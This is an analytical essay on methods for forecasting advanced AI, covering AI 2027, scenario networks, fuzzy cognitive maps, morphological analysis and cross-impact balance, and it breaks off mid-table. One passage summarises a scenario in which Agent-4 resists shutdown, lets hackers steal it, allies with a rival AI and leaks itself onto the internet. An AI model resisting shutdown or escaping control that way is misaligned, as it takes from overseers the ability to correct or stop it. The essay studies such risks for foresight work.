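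That reply has its own problem, because a writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include a shock, such as a war or a major scandal, that has a 3% chance of happening each month. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such shock is about 63%. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation, criticised the story as unrealistically smooth for this reason. Lifland used the same 3% to explain the difficulty, and said the team should perhaps have included more wild events, though critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi defended a later scenario by the team, arguing that a future without any unlikely events would be even less likely. This is right about the future as a whole, but it doesn't help a writer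 choose which unlikely event to include.

The title caused further confusion. Many readers took 2027 to be the date by which the team thought superhuman AI more likely than not, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the front page to correct this. The team had considered 2027 the single most likely year, or mode, while their medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the mode because the technology could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15% and 2029 12%, and spreads the remaining 53% thinly over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030 or after. Kokotajlo's median was also 2027 when the team started writing. It had moved to 2028 by publication, but the team kept the date because shifting the whole story by a year would have taken a great deal of rewriting.

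### How the dates have held up

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in August 2021 that covered the years to 2026. It got many things wrong, but it anticipated American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason in steps before answering. For AI 2027, the team made more of its claims measurable, and it graded the first batch in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

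| Claim for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, reaches 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| Other companies are 3–9 months behind the leader | 0–2 months among the top American companies |
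| Agents for everyday tasks struggle to find users | Correct |

Overall, the team estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 at the earliest and could last until mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches people at all intellectual work had moved later, to about 2030.

The forecasts then moved back towards the story. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding agents had improved faster than the three had expected, and one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion. Marcus had expected such agents to remain buggy demonstrations for years. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original timelines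 and predicted slower progress, wrote a year after the story was published that many of its specific claims had come uncomfortably close to reality.

The latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November 2026. It used an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would sooner give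 up all its human researchers than its AI ones. In the story, Agent-4 reaches that point in September 2027.

The METR estimate has wide margins, since its authors would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, real progress would probably still be behind the story's. But several of the update's other methods also point to 2027 or 2028, including one that extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research that AI already does. Lifland and colleagues admit that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors. As of December 2026, the story's dates look about right or slightly late, though its authors had thought them too early for most of a year.

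All this concerns speed. The theft, the sabotage and the committee vote are set in 2027, so nobody can grade them yet. But the story also assumed that OpenBrain's nearest American rivals would be at least three months behind, and that premise has already failed. This affects the vote, because a company that slows down for two or three months when a competitor is one month behind loses its lead, and the safer AI it builds may not be the one that determines the outcome.

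### Changing the story

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a branch that starts from this closer race. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind and supposes that Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies itself with DeepCent's AI. When the American president orders OpenBrain to switch it off, it leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination. Shutting down a misaligned AI saves the world in the slowdown ending, but in this branch the shutdown comes too late to contain the danger.

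Veld kept the original dates so that readers could see the effect of his two main changes. But he also made alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and the AIs more persuasive, so readers cannot cleanly separate the effects, as with the British government's five scenarios. The escape seems to follow more from Agent-4's resistance than from the number of companies, but a third version with three companies and a compliant AI would test this better.

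The team's tabletop exercise, which resembles the game Intelligence Rising, produces variations on the scenario with less effort. Eight to 14 people play for four hours. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when OpenBrain has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen it. The organisers chose this moment because it is the last one they feel they can predict with any confidence. Most games end with superintelligence, and all of them include cyberattacks. The games differ in whether the AI follows human intentions. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have led to a world war.

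The organisers also change which government takes the danger seriously. In one version, an alarmed and competent American government tries to arrange an international pause, and in another China's government plays that part. The other human players act as their real counterparts probably would, and the player who represents the AIs draws their goals at random, so the AIs may be harmless, dangerous or mixed. The humans easily won one session of the American version because they managed to pause, but the AIs easily won one session of the Chinese version. China had less computing power and could offer little to an American government that was content to race, whereas the US could always threaten to go ahead alone. These were single games, and Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more aggressively. Still, they suggest that a policy's success can depend on which government proposes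 it, which a story with a fixed cast would not show.

The AI Futures Project's next full-length scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), has a different purpose, which is to describe what the team thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* compares this "Plan A" with four other courses the US could take. According to the company blog Timewell, the team gives Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance.

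In *Plan A*, Thomas Larsen (2026) says he wants many competing scenarios at this level of detail, some of them predictions and others plans. His list includes an indefinite halt, treaties that limit each country's stock of AI chips, and a single international laboratory. The AI Futures Project had offered $2,500 for good alternatives to AI 2027, but Lifland was disappointed by how few people wrote one. The time it takes to write a scenario is probably a large part of the reason. AI 2027 took more than a year and AI 2040 took most of another, so at that pace the team would need about a decade to write ten.

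## Gruetzemacher's proposals for networks of scenarios

Ten scenarios as detailed as AI 2027 would overlap a great deal, because many would need the same theft, election or technical breakthrough. In a network of scenarios, the writers describe each event once, in a few lines, and draw arrows to the events it could lead to. Ross Gruetzemacher, then a doctoral student at Auburn University, proposed this approach for AI in 2019. He started from an earlier attempt to chart the way to human-level AI, which had disappointed its organisers.

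### The 2009 roadmap workshop

In October 2009, 13 researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap to AI with the general abilities of a human. A technology roadmap usually shows a single line of milestones from a known starting point to an agreed goal. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reports that the group began with neither. For the goal, the group borrowed a test from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which requires a machine to be able to do most of the work that people are paid for. The starting point was harder to agree on because each school of AI research assumed a different one. The group finally took child development as its model and drew a grid, with one axis based on Jean Piaget's stages in the development of children's thinking and the other on Lev Vygotsky's theory of how children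 learn through other people and the tools of their culture.

The participants placed seven milestones, which they called scenarios, on the grid: learning to play any video game, understanding a scene or story, learning at preschool, reading with comprehension, learning at school, making coffee in a stranger's house (a test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak) and passing Nilsson's employment test. The grid shows which milestones demand more mature abilities, but it doesn't show routes from one to the next.

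Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, trace this result to a lack of agreement. All 13 participants worked mainly on human-level AI, but they tended to favour roadmaps that suited their own research. The organisers compared the problem to a mountain with many paths to the top, where nobody can tell from below which is easiest. Gruetzemacher and his supervisor David Paradice replied that people do map mountains, and that a map of branching and crossing routes is useful even if it doesn't show which is best. They also thought the old milestones were out of date. By 2019, AI's advances in video games and language had arguably covered more than half of the grid, though the two warned that this didn't mean AI was halfway to human level.

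They called the workshop's failure the best evidence for trying other techniques. But the failure of one method with one small group is weak evidence that another would succeed. A better argument is that a network can accommodate the disagreement that made the roadmap fail. Two researchers who would never agree on a single path can each add their own, and the network then shows which milestones the paths share. The risk is that the network becomes a collection of everyone's favourite research programmes.

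### Scenarios joined by arrows

Traditional methods yield two to eight separate scenarios, according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice. *From scenario planning to scenario network mapping* (List, 2007) illustrates the problem with treating scenarios as separate, using four scenarios published in 1997 for the internet in 2000. They came from a matrix with interactive versus passive use on one axis and mass versus minority use on the other. All four came true at once, as people both played games and watched programmes online, and the web served both large and small audiences. The matrix had sorted internet use into four types, but its readers took them for alternative futures. A matrix with open versus closed AI models on one axis could mislead in the same way, because some companies release their models while others keep theirs private.

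Gruetzemacher and Paradice used the name "scenario mapping" for methods that set no limit on the number of scenarios and represent them as a directed graph. Each scenario is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first scenario helps to cause the second.

A small graph can represent many stories. Suppose that 50 events are arranged in ten successive steps of five, and that each event has arrows to two events in the next step. The graph has only 90 arrows but contains 5 × 2⁹, or 2,560, routes from the first step to the last. Some of those routes will not make sense, because an arrow shows what one event can lead to regardless of what came before it. For example, a route might include a strict treaty in its second step and, in its sixth, an arms race that the treaty had ruled out.

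### Four half-days with 20 people

Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought the most promising technique for studying human-level AI was scenario network mapping, which Dennis List developed for his 2005 doctoral thesis in Australia. List designed it for people with no experience of scenario work. About 20 participants, from as many of the affected groups as possible, meet for four half-day workshops. A group mapping the next ten years of AI might include chip engineers, civil servants, trade unionists and security officials.

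Participants begin with the present, and may write several versions of it because people disagree about the present as well as the future. They work forwards from each version, asking what it could lead to and what might follow from that. Then they choose a few distant endpoints and work backwards. When List did this with a group of service clubs, the members proposed three routes: hardly any change, a business-like reorganisation, and a return to the clubs' original purpose. A group studying AI might choose a world with a binding treaty and a world in which one company dominates, and ask what would have to happen just before each.

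Next, the participants fill the space between with event trees. In each tree, the trunk is an event, the roots are its causes and the branches are its results. List adapted this picture from a German aid agency's method for analysing social problems. He assumes that every event has more than one cause and usually more than one outcome. For the theft of a leading AI model, the roots might be a foreign government that wants the model, hackers able to take it, and weak security at the company. The branches might be faster progress abroad and soldiers guarding the laboratory at home. Either branch can be a root of another tree, which links the trees into a network.

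A group typically collects about 200 events, which List found too many for anyone to comprehend. The participants therefore merge them into 40 or 50 larger scenarios (30 to 50, according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice). Merging relies on what List calls the holonic principle, that every scenario is a whole in itself, a part of something larger and a system of smaller parts. For example, "The government takes control of an AI company" might combine an emergency law, a court case and the resignation of half the researchers. A lawyer interested in the court case can separate the scenario into its parts again and map them.

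In the last stage, participants examine each arrow and ask how the first event would lead to the second, who could make that happen, by what means, and why they would want to. The answers form a layer of motives beneath the events, and the values and beliefs that produce those motives form another layer below. There are usually fewer motives than arrows, because one motive can drive many events. Participants can also use the motives to find events they had missed. For example, if fear of falling behind explains why a government stole a model, the same government might try to hire the people who built it.

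### Adding numbers to a map

A cognitive map is a simpler kind of graph, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced in the 1970s to record what people believe about causes. Its nodes are often quantities, and each arrow between them has a plus or a minus sign. A plus on the arrow from rivalry to the pace of AI development, for example, means that more rivalry makes development faster. Planners use such maps to compare how different organisations understand a shared problem. But when one arrow pushes a quantity up and another pushes it down, the signs alone don't show whether it will rise or fall.

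Bart Kosko's fuzzy cognitive maps, from the 1980s, deal with this by adding numbers. Each node has a value between 0 and 1, and each arrow has a weight for the strength of its effect. The following map has four nodes and six arrows, with weights invented for illustration.

| Arrow | Weight |
|---|---|
| Rivalry → pace of development | +0.3 |
| Rivalry → strictness of safety testing | −0.2 |
| Pace → serious incidents | +0.4 |
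| Testing → pace | −0.2 |
| Testing → incidents | −0.3 |
| Incidents → testing | +0.5 |

Modellers use several rules to update a map. One simple rule takes a node's old value and adds, for every incoming arrow, the weight times the old value of the node at the other end:

new value = old value + sum of (weight × value of the node the arrow comes from)

Any value below 0 becomes 0, and any value above 1 becomes 1. If rivalry starts at 0.8, testing at 0.4 and incidents at 0.1, the new value for testing is 0.4 − (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.29. The second update uses the results of the first, in which incidents rose to 0.18, so testing becomes 0.29 − (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.18) = 0.22.

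| Node | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pace | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Testing | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Incidents | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Testing gets laxer in the first two rounds because the pressure of rivalry outweighs the alarm over incidents. In the third round, the alarm outweighs the pressure and testing starts to recover. Few people would predict that turning point from the signs alone, and the method's main attraction is that it reveals such turning points.

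The numbers can also give a false sense of precision. With these weights, pace, testing and incidents all reach 1 by the sixth round and stay there, so the world has the strictest possible testing and constant disasters. If the weight from testing to incidents is −0.5 instead of −0.3, incidents still climb to 1 but begin to fall in the eighth round. It is hard to imagine what evidence an expert could use to choose between the two weights. The map also gives no dates, because a round doesn't correspond to a month or a year.

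### The holistic framework

Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, argued that dates alone were of little use, although many people wanted them from AI forecasters. He defined transformative AI as any set of AI technologies that could dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life. His new method, judgmental distillation mapping, was meant to produce both a map and dates.

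A forecasting team first gathers measured trends, expert forecasts and scenarios, some of them from a network-mapping workshop. It then uses interviews and questionnaires to reduce this material to a graph of perhaps six to 20 technologies. Experts can forecast the nearest-term technologies directly, giving a spread of possible dates for each. A computer simulation then generates dates for the later technologies.

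Suppose a household robot needs both better hands and better planning software, and forecasters give each an even chance of arriving by 2032. The computer draws a date for each advance from the forecasters' probability distributions, takes the later date as the robot's arrival, and repeats this thousands of times. If the two advances are independent, the robot arrives by 2032 in about a quarter of the runs. A forecaster who estimated the robot's arrival without considering the two advances separately might easily have given it an even chance too.

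Gruetzemacher admitted that the resulting map would leave out political and social factors. He therefore added a planning stage, in which people who need not be AI experts use the map to write three or four ordinary scenarios for politicians and the public, build a more detailed scenario network that might be too sensitive to publish, and play a strategic role-playing game that trains them and improves the scenarios. He went on to study the game with Avin, in work on AI races that he and colleagues later published. The whole cycle might repeat each year, with the last map guiding the next round of questions.

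It is not entirely clear how much of this he carried out. The example map in the 2019 paper used random dates, so it was not a forecast. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2020), he mentions developing and demonstrating two new scenario mapping techniques and generating some forecasts. A month later, a paper with him as lead author described his proposed techniques as not yet demonstrated in practice. Perhaps the dissertation contained small trials, and he and his co-authors meant a test by other people or at full scale. The yearly cycle, with a large panel of experts and a professional forecasting team, seems to have remained a proposal.

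### What the experts thought of the methods

*Forecasting AI Progress* (August 2020) reports a completed study in which Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked experts which questions and methods AI forecasters should prioritize. They adapted the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part, and 12 of those went on to score the results, rating 29 methods from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

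| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and role-play games | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 4.08 |
| Methods that combine statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Average of all 29 methods | 3.64 | 3.88 |

Games came sixth for feasibility but second from last for importance. By contrast, the experts scored finding the most plausible paths to various forms of transformative AI, the question behind Gruetzemacher's maps, at 4.2 for importance but only 2.83 for feasibility. Combined methods got the top score, which gives his framework some support in principle, though only six people rated their importance.

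Games may have scored low because the study was about forecasting progress, and a game about how governments respond to AI may do little to predict when a technical advance will arrive. The researchers mostly looked for people with experience in economics or forecasting, and invited just two for their experience with workshops or scenario planning. Nine people rated the importance of games, so one or two high ratings could have raised the average noticeably.

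### An earlier graph of catastrophe

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), three years before Gruetzemacher's proposals, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute drew a graph of how AI could go wrong. They used a fault tree, a tool that engineers apply to nuclear power plants. It starts from a disaster at the top and works down to the events that could combine to cause it. In their tree, the disaster is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has grown out of a weaker AI able to improve itself. A superintelligence is an AI much more intelligent than humans in every respect.

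Barrett and Baum join six conditions for this catastrophe with an AND gate, so preventing any one of them prevents it. Superintelligence must be possible by this route, people must build the AI that starts the process, and attempts to contain it must fail. Its developers must also fail to give it safe goals, the AI must not make its goals safe by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on them. Lower in the tree, OR gates can mark places where one cause is enough. In an ordinary network, two arrows into an event don't show whether both causes are necessary.

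The model also includes decision points where people could intervene, for example by setting up boards to review risky research or by confining an AI so that it can only answer questions. Barrett and Baum discuss why these interventions might fail. A review board, for example, could miss a secret project or have no authority over research in another country. They assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

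The fault tree takes its structure from published work, whereas List would have held a workshop. Readers can therefore look up the argument behind each branch, but the tree also inherits that literature's focus on self-improving AI. A fault tree is better than a scenario network for finding what would block one known disaster, but worse for discovering outcomes nobody has named yet. It also has no loops, so it can't show incidents leading to stricter testing, which then reduces incidents.

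### Using a map of 50 events

Even a well-made network is hard to use. Nobody can read 2,560 routes, and examining 90 arrows at five minutes each would take seven and a half hours, about half the time in List's four workshops. A health minister deciding on a contract with a foreign AI company also needs to know which part of the network matters for that decision. Gruetzemacher proposed giving politicians a few ordinary stories and keeping the network for specialists. This returns to a small set of scenarios, but specialists can also see the neighbouring ones and how each story might turn into another.

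The arrows depend on experts, the same kind of people who failed to agree in 2009. Drawing their beliefs as a graph doesn't make the beliefs more accurate, and in judgmental distillation mapping the forecasting team adds its own judgement when it divides up the questions and combines the answers. Gruetzemacher saw the heavy use of experts as both a weakness and a strength, because statistics are of little help with events that have never happened. He suggested testing the method on forecasts one to three years ahead, which would at least show whether the near-term part of a map deserved any trust. A critic can also dispute the arrows one at a time, as with the steps of a detailed scenario.

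For AI risk, the most serious gap in the method is its handling of strategic choice. List's workshop ends by asking who would make each event happen and why, because it assumes that people drive the human future. When Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapted the method to the technical paths to human-level AI, the nodes became components and capabilities, and those questions lost most of their purpose. A technical map may show that better memory leads to more capable agents, but not that a company will hide the result or that a government will seize the company. Adding such events as nodes only partly solves the problem, because a government's response depends on what it believes its rival will do next, and the rival may be bluffing. Gruetzemacher's framework left strategic choices to the planning stage and the game.

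A network is also limited to the events and links that participants propose. If nobody imagines very capable AI that hardly anyone uses, the network won't include it. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, a call for participants in a later project, named Gruetzemacher and Avin as exceptions to a general lack of comprehensive scenario modelling. That project used morphological analysis, which begins by listing every combination, including those that no participant would have thought of.

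## Enumerating every consistent combination

In general morphological analysis, analysts list the drivers of a problem and the values each driver could take, then treat every combination of values as a possible future until they find a reason to reject it. The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s and used it to look for new kinds of jet engine.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied this method to AI risk in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. All three worked at the National Intelligence University, a US government institution that teaches intelligence officers. They published the final version in the journal *Futures* in August 2023. They described the future of advanced AI with 14 drivers ("dimensions"), each with three or four possible values ("conditions").

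| Dimension | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Capability | About as today; moderate; many interacting systems; human-level in everything |
| Speed of transition | Slow; moderate and uncontrolled; moderate and competitive; fast |
| Spread | Open to everyone; several leading companies; one laboratory or state programme |
| Timeline | Under 20 years; 20 to 40 years; over 40 years |
| Technical approach | Current methods; new methods; a mixture |
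| Accelerant | Better use of existing chips; a new insight; robot bodies or new kinds of data |
| Race dynamics | Cooperation; isolation; monopoly; arms race |
| Main danger | Misuse; system failures; gradual damage to society |
| Main technical problem | Giving AI the right goal; power-seeking; hidden goals learned in training |
| Safety techniques | Current ones suffice; new ones needed; a custom one for each system |
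| Developer | Coalition of states; one state; company or other institution; individual |
| Region | US and Western Europe; Asia-Pacific; elsewhere |
| International governance | Weak; moderate; strong |
| Company safety standards | Falling; moderate; strong |

Kilian and colleagues count 47 conditions and 15,116,544 combinations. The number of combinations matches this list, but the number of conditions is one too high. Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, which gives 16 + 30 = 46 conditions and 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544 combinations. The miscount does not affect the results, but the total grows so quickly that a real 47th condition would add at least 3.7 million combinations.

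### Fewer than a thousand checks

An analyst reading one combination a minute without a break would need almost 29 years to read them all. Cross-consistency assessment makes the job manageable because each pair of contradictory conditions rules out every combination that contains both.

The 46 conditions form 1,035 pairs. In 54 of these, both conditions are alternatives within the same dimension, so they never appear together. That leaves 981 pairs to check, or about 16 hours' work at a minute each.

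For example, "about as today" means that AI makes only marginal progress, while "under 20 years" means that it can do most human cognitive tasks before 2040, so the two cannot both be true. Capability has four conditions and timeline has three, so ruling out this pair removes a twelfth of all configurations, or 1,259,712. If the panel also decides that AI cannot stay about as capable as today and go through a fast transition, the total removed rises to 1,889,568, or an eighth.

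The result depends heavily on how strict the panel is. A configuration of 14 conditions contains 91 pairs, and it survives only if the panel accepts all of them. If the panel struck out 5% of the pairs at random, about 142,000 configurations would remain on average. If it struck out 10%, only about 1,000 would. Real contradictions are not random, but a panel that mistakes unfamiliar combinations for impossible ones will still delete hundreds of thousands of configurations, and nobody will see them.

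Pairwise checks also miss contradictions that involve three conditions at once. Özcan and colleagues therefore ruled out triplets as well as pairs in their nine-driver exercise, which was a small morphological analysis.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) is a study of what traces of technology a distant observer might detect on a future Earth. Instead of a yes or no, the researchers gave each pair a score from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. They had the language model Claude draft arguments about the pairs, but made the final decisions themselves. This division of labour seems sensible, since a written argument for each pair also lets an outsider dispute a deletion.

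### A survey of single conditions

Kilian and colleagues thought AI too contested a subject for the usual small panel of experts, so they sought opinions from universities, AI companies, organisations that study existential risk, defence and intelligence analysts, and online forums about AI alignment. Some respondents worked at DeepMind or OpenAI. The team received 79 completed surveys on how likely the conditions were and 42 on how much impact they would have. Participants found the questions about impact harder to answer.

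The rating sheet, *AI Alternative Futures*, has one row for each of the 46 conditions, with a menu for likelihood and another for impact. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition on its own, because they planned to evaluate interactions between conditions separately.

Respondents gave the highest impact scores, out of 100, to a fast transition (88), an arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence or power (84). They thought it most likely that the US or Western Europe would develop advanced AI first (78), that system failures would be the main danger (74), and that giving AI the right goal would be the main technical problem (74). For likelihood, development by several leading companies scored 66, a fast transition scored 45, and development confined to one laboratory or programme scored 38. Kilian and colleagues read these likelihood scores as a move away from the older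 picture in which one group suddenly builds a superintelligence. Power-seeking scored high on both scales, with 65 for likelihood.

The likelihood scores are not probabilities, although the study often writes them as percentages. Respondents gave a timeline under 20 years a score of 42, one of 20 to 40 years a 66, and one over 40 years a 43. These timelines are mutually exclusive, but their scores add up to 151%. The team had told participants to treat the exercise as a ranking, and the scores make sense only as a ranking. The timeline ratings also predate ChatGPT, which came out a few weeks after Kilian and colleagues posted the preprint on 6 November 2022.

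### Interactions that nobody measured

Kilian and colleagues scored a pair of conditions by averaging their likelihood ratings. Human-level AI was rated 51 and a competitive transition 55, so the pair scored 53. This score cannot be the chance of both happening, because that chance can't be higher than the chance of the less likely one. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 28%.

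Averaging also hides contradictions. Capability "about as today" scored 27 and a timeline under 20 years scored 42, so this impossible pair averages 34.5. Two conditions that strongly reinforce each other would get the same average if their separate ratings were also 27 and 42. The survey therefore contains no information about which conditions belong together, which is what a consistency assessment is meant to establish.

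The study includes a step with that name, but it seems to have removed very little. The team's only example of an inconsistent pair is a condition matched with itself. After this step, 1,120 pairs remained, although only 981 pairs are possible between conditions from different dimensions. Even if pairs within a dimension are counted, 47 conditions form only 1,081 pairs, so some pairs must have been included twice or some conditions must still have been matched with themselves. Kilian and colleagues do not report how many of the 15 million configurations remained.

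They also calculated correlations between the ratings and drew the strong ones as a network. The ratings for race dynamics and type of developer, for instance, had a correlation of 0.993. They took such figures as evidence that one condition could influence another. But this correlation shows at most that people who rate an arms race as likely also tend to rate a state developer as likely. Some of it may come from people who give high scores to everything. A respondent could also believe that two conditions are both likely and that each would prevent the other, and a reader could not tell this from the ratings.

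Finally, Kilian and colleagues sorted the pairs into groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the program places that many centres among the data points. It then assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The team chose four groups and turned each into a scenario.

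| Scenario | Main features | Advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | States turn inward, AI stays weak and open to all, and criminals misuse it | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Several large companies compete, and technology outpaces institutions | About 2042–2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited agents interact and become hard to control | About 2042–2062 |
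| Emergence | An arms race outside the West leads to a sudden jump in one secret programme | Before about 2042 |

Emergence had the highest impact and the lowest likelihood. The scenarios are reasonable stories, and Shadow Intelligent Networks covers a danger that accounts of a single superintelligence leave out. But k-means groups conditions with similar scores, whether or not they would occur in the same world, which may explain some odd combinations. In Accelerating Change, the main accelerant is robot bodies or new kinds of data, which Kilian and colleagues call less intuitive. That condition scored 47 for impact and 54 for likelihood, close to the 50 and 55 for the scenario's competitive transition.

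The study's most useful product is probably its list of dimensions, with a written definition for every condition. A panel could take the list and spend two or three days checking the 981 pairs of conditions for consistency. The published study, though, went from 15 million combinations to four stories, the same number a two-by-two matrix produces, without testing which combinations were possible.

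### Adding up influences

Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, does measure interactions. Experts score how far each value of one driver supports or hinders each value of another, usually from −3 to +3. To test a configuration, the analyst takes one driver at a time and adds up the support that each of its possible values gets from all the other drivers:

support for a value = sum of the scores it receives from the current values of the other drivers

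The configuration is consistent if each driver's value has at least as much support as any alternative. The table gives invented scores for three drivers. Lax testing and few incidents get the same scores with the sign reversed.

| Current value | Support for strict testing | Support for many incidents |
|---|---|---|
| High rivalry | −2 | +1 |
| Low rivalry | +2 | −1 |
| Strict testing | – | −2 |
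| Lax testing | – | +2 |
| Many incidents | +3 | – |
| Few incidents | −1 | – |

Suppose that rivalry is low, testing is strict and incidents are few. Strict testing scores 2 − 1 = +1, so lax testing scores −1 and strict testing is favored. Many incidents score −1 − 2 = −3, so few incidents are favored too. Nothing in the table affects rivalry, so its two values tie at zero. This is the only consistent configuration of the eight.

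If rivalry is high, no combination of testing and incident levels is consistent. Strict testing reduces incidents, few incidents and high rivalry make testing lax, lax testing increases incidents, and more incidents make testing strict again. A world that keeps cycling this way is quite plausible, but a search for consistent combinations would discard it. Analysts can find such cycles by updating the drivers repeatedly, as with a fuzzy cognitive map.

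The main practical obstacle is the number of judgements a panel must make. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) uses 15 drivers with three values each, which allow 14,348,907 configurations. Influence between drivers runs in both directions, so a full table has 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. At one minute per score, a panel would need more than 31 hours, not counting discussion.

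### Five experts played by one model

Ross and Ross gave this work to a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the European context. The model chose the 15 drivers, defined their values and filled in the table. They instructed it to have the experts challenge one another and not agree too quickly, then to record one consensus and the reasons for it. The transcripts of all the simulated workshops run to more than 250,000 words.

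Every score in the table came with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The computer varied the scores slightly, with larger changes where confidence was low, and added random shocks to generate 10,000 paths from 2025 to 2050. Varying the scores addresses one weakness of hand-made tables, since a scenario that disappears when a few scores change slightly deserves less trust than one that survives. A second simulated panel, made up of ten interest groups, compared four of the paths and picked one in which Germany reaches net-zero emissions.

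Ross and Ross say that the procedure takes days where a conventional exercise takes months, and that anyone can rerun it with a different panel. Both are advantages, especially for a subject that changes as fast as AI. But one model plays all five experts, so their judgments draw on the same training data. If the model is wrong about how governments behave, the policy expert and the society expert will probably share the error, however much they argue. Ross and Ross do not compare the panel's scores with those of human specialists, so we don't know how much they would differ. They also told the second panel to prefer paths that reach net zero, so its choice is not evidence that such a path is likely.

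Cross-impact balance has two further limits. Ross and Ross warn that a configuration can satisfy the method's arithmetic and still make little sense as a story. They add that the method looks for stable states and does not model a break after which the old influences no longer apply. This would be a serious gap in a study of advanced AI, because a table that describes how companies and regulators affect one another in 2026 may be useless once AI systems do most of the research.

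### Planning with a budget of events

Morphological analysis and the usual form of cross-impact balance produce combinations of values, but someone still has to explain how the world reaches them. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues described in October 2026, also generates the sequence of events. It uses automated planning, a branch of AI in which a computer searches for actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. Polyscene searches for every different ending it can reach within a fixed number of events, rather than for a way to reach a goal.

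The analyst must supply the starting state, the possible actions, and each action's preconditions and effects. The analyst also specifies what each actor wants, which facts can never hold together, which drivers distinguish one ending from another, and what the organisation is worried about. Abdelwahed and colleagues turn the five usual criteria for scenarios into rules. An actor's action must serve one of its aims, respond to another actor, or enable an action that does. Something the organisation cares about must have changed by the end, and the ending must differ from what the organisation expected. The program keeps only one story for each ending.

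A simplified version of Shell's oil exercise shows how the rules work. It has five possible events: war breaks out in the Middle East, an oil-importing country resupplies its ally, the producers' cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, and the importer's economy grows. A resupply requires a war, an embargo requires a resupply, and growth requires a split. With at most three events, there are 14 possible sequences, including one in which nothing happens. Ten fail because a war or a split has no consequences in the story. Two more fail because the importer's ability to buy oil ends up unchanged. The remaining two are a war followed by a resupply and then an embargo, and a split followed by growth.

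### The test on six countries

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on past events. They chose China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and set the starting date at 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can end at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible endings. The team wrote 65 types of action, from public statements to military attacks, based on an existing classification of political events. A script then read one week of machine-coded news and rated each pair as neutral, tense, hostile or in conflict.

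With a budget of five events, Polyscene produced eight scenarios in about eight seconds. Five pairs were at war in at least one scenario.

| Pair at war in a scenario | Rating at the start | By 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
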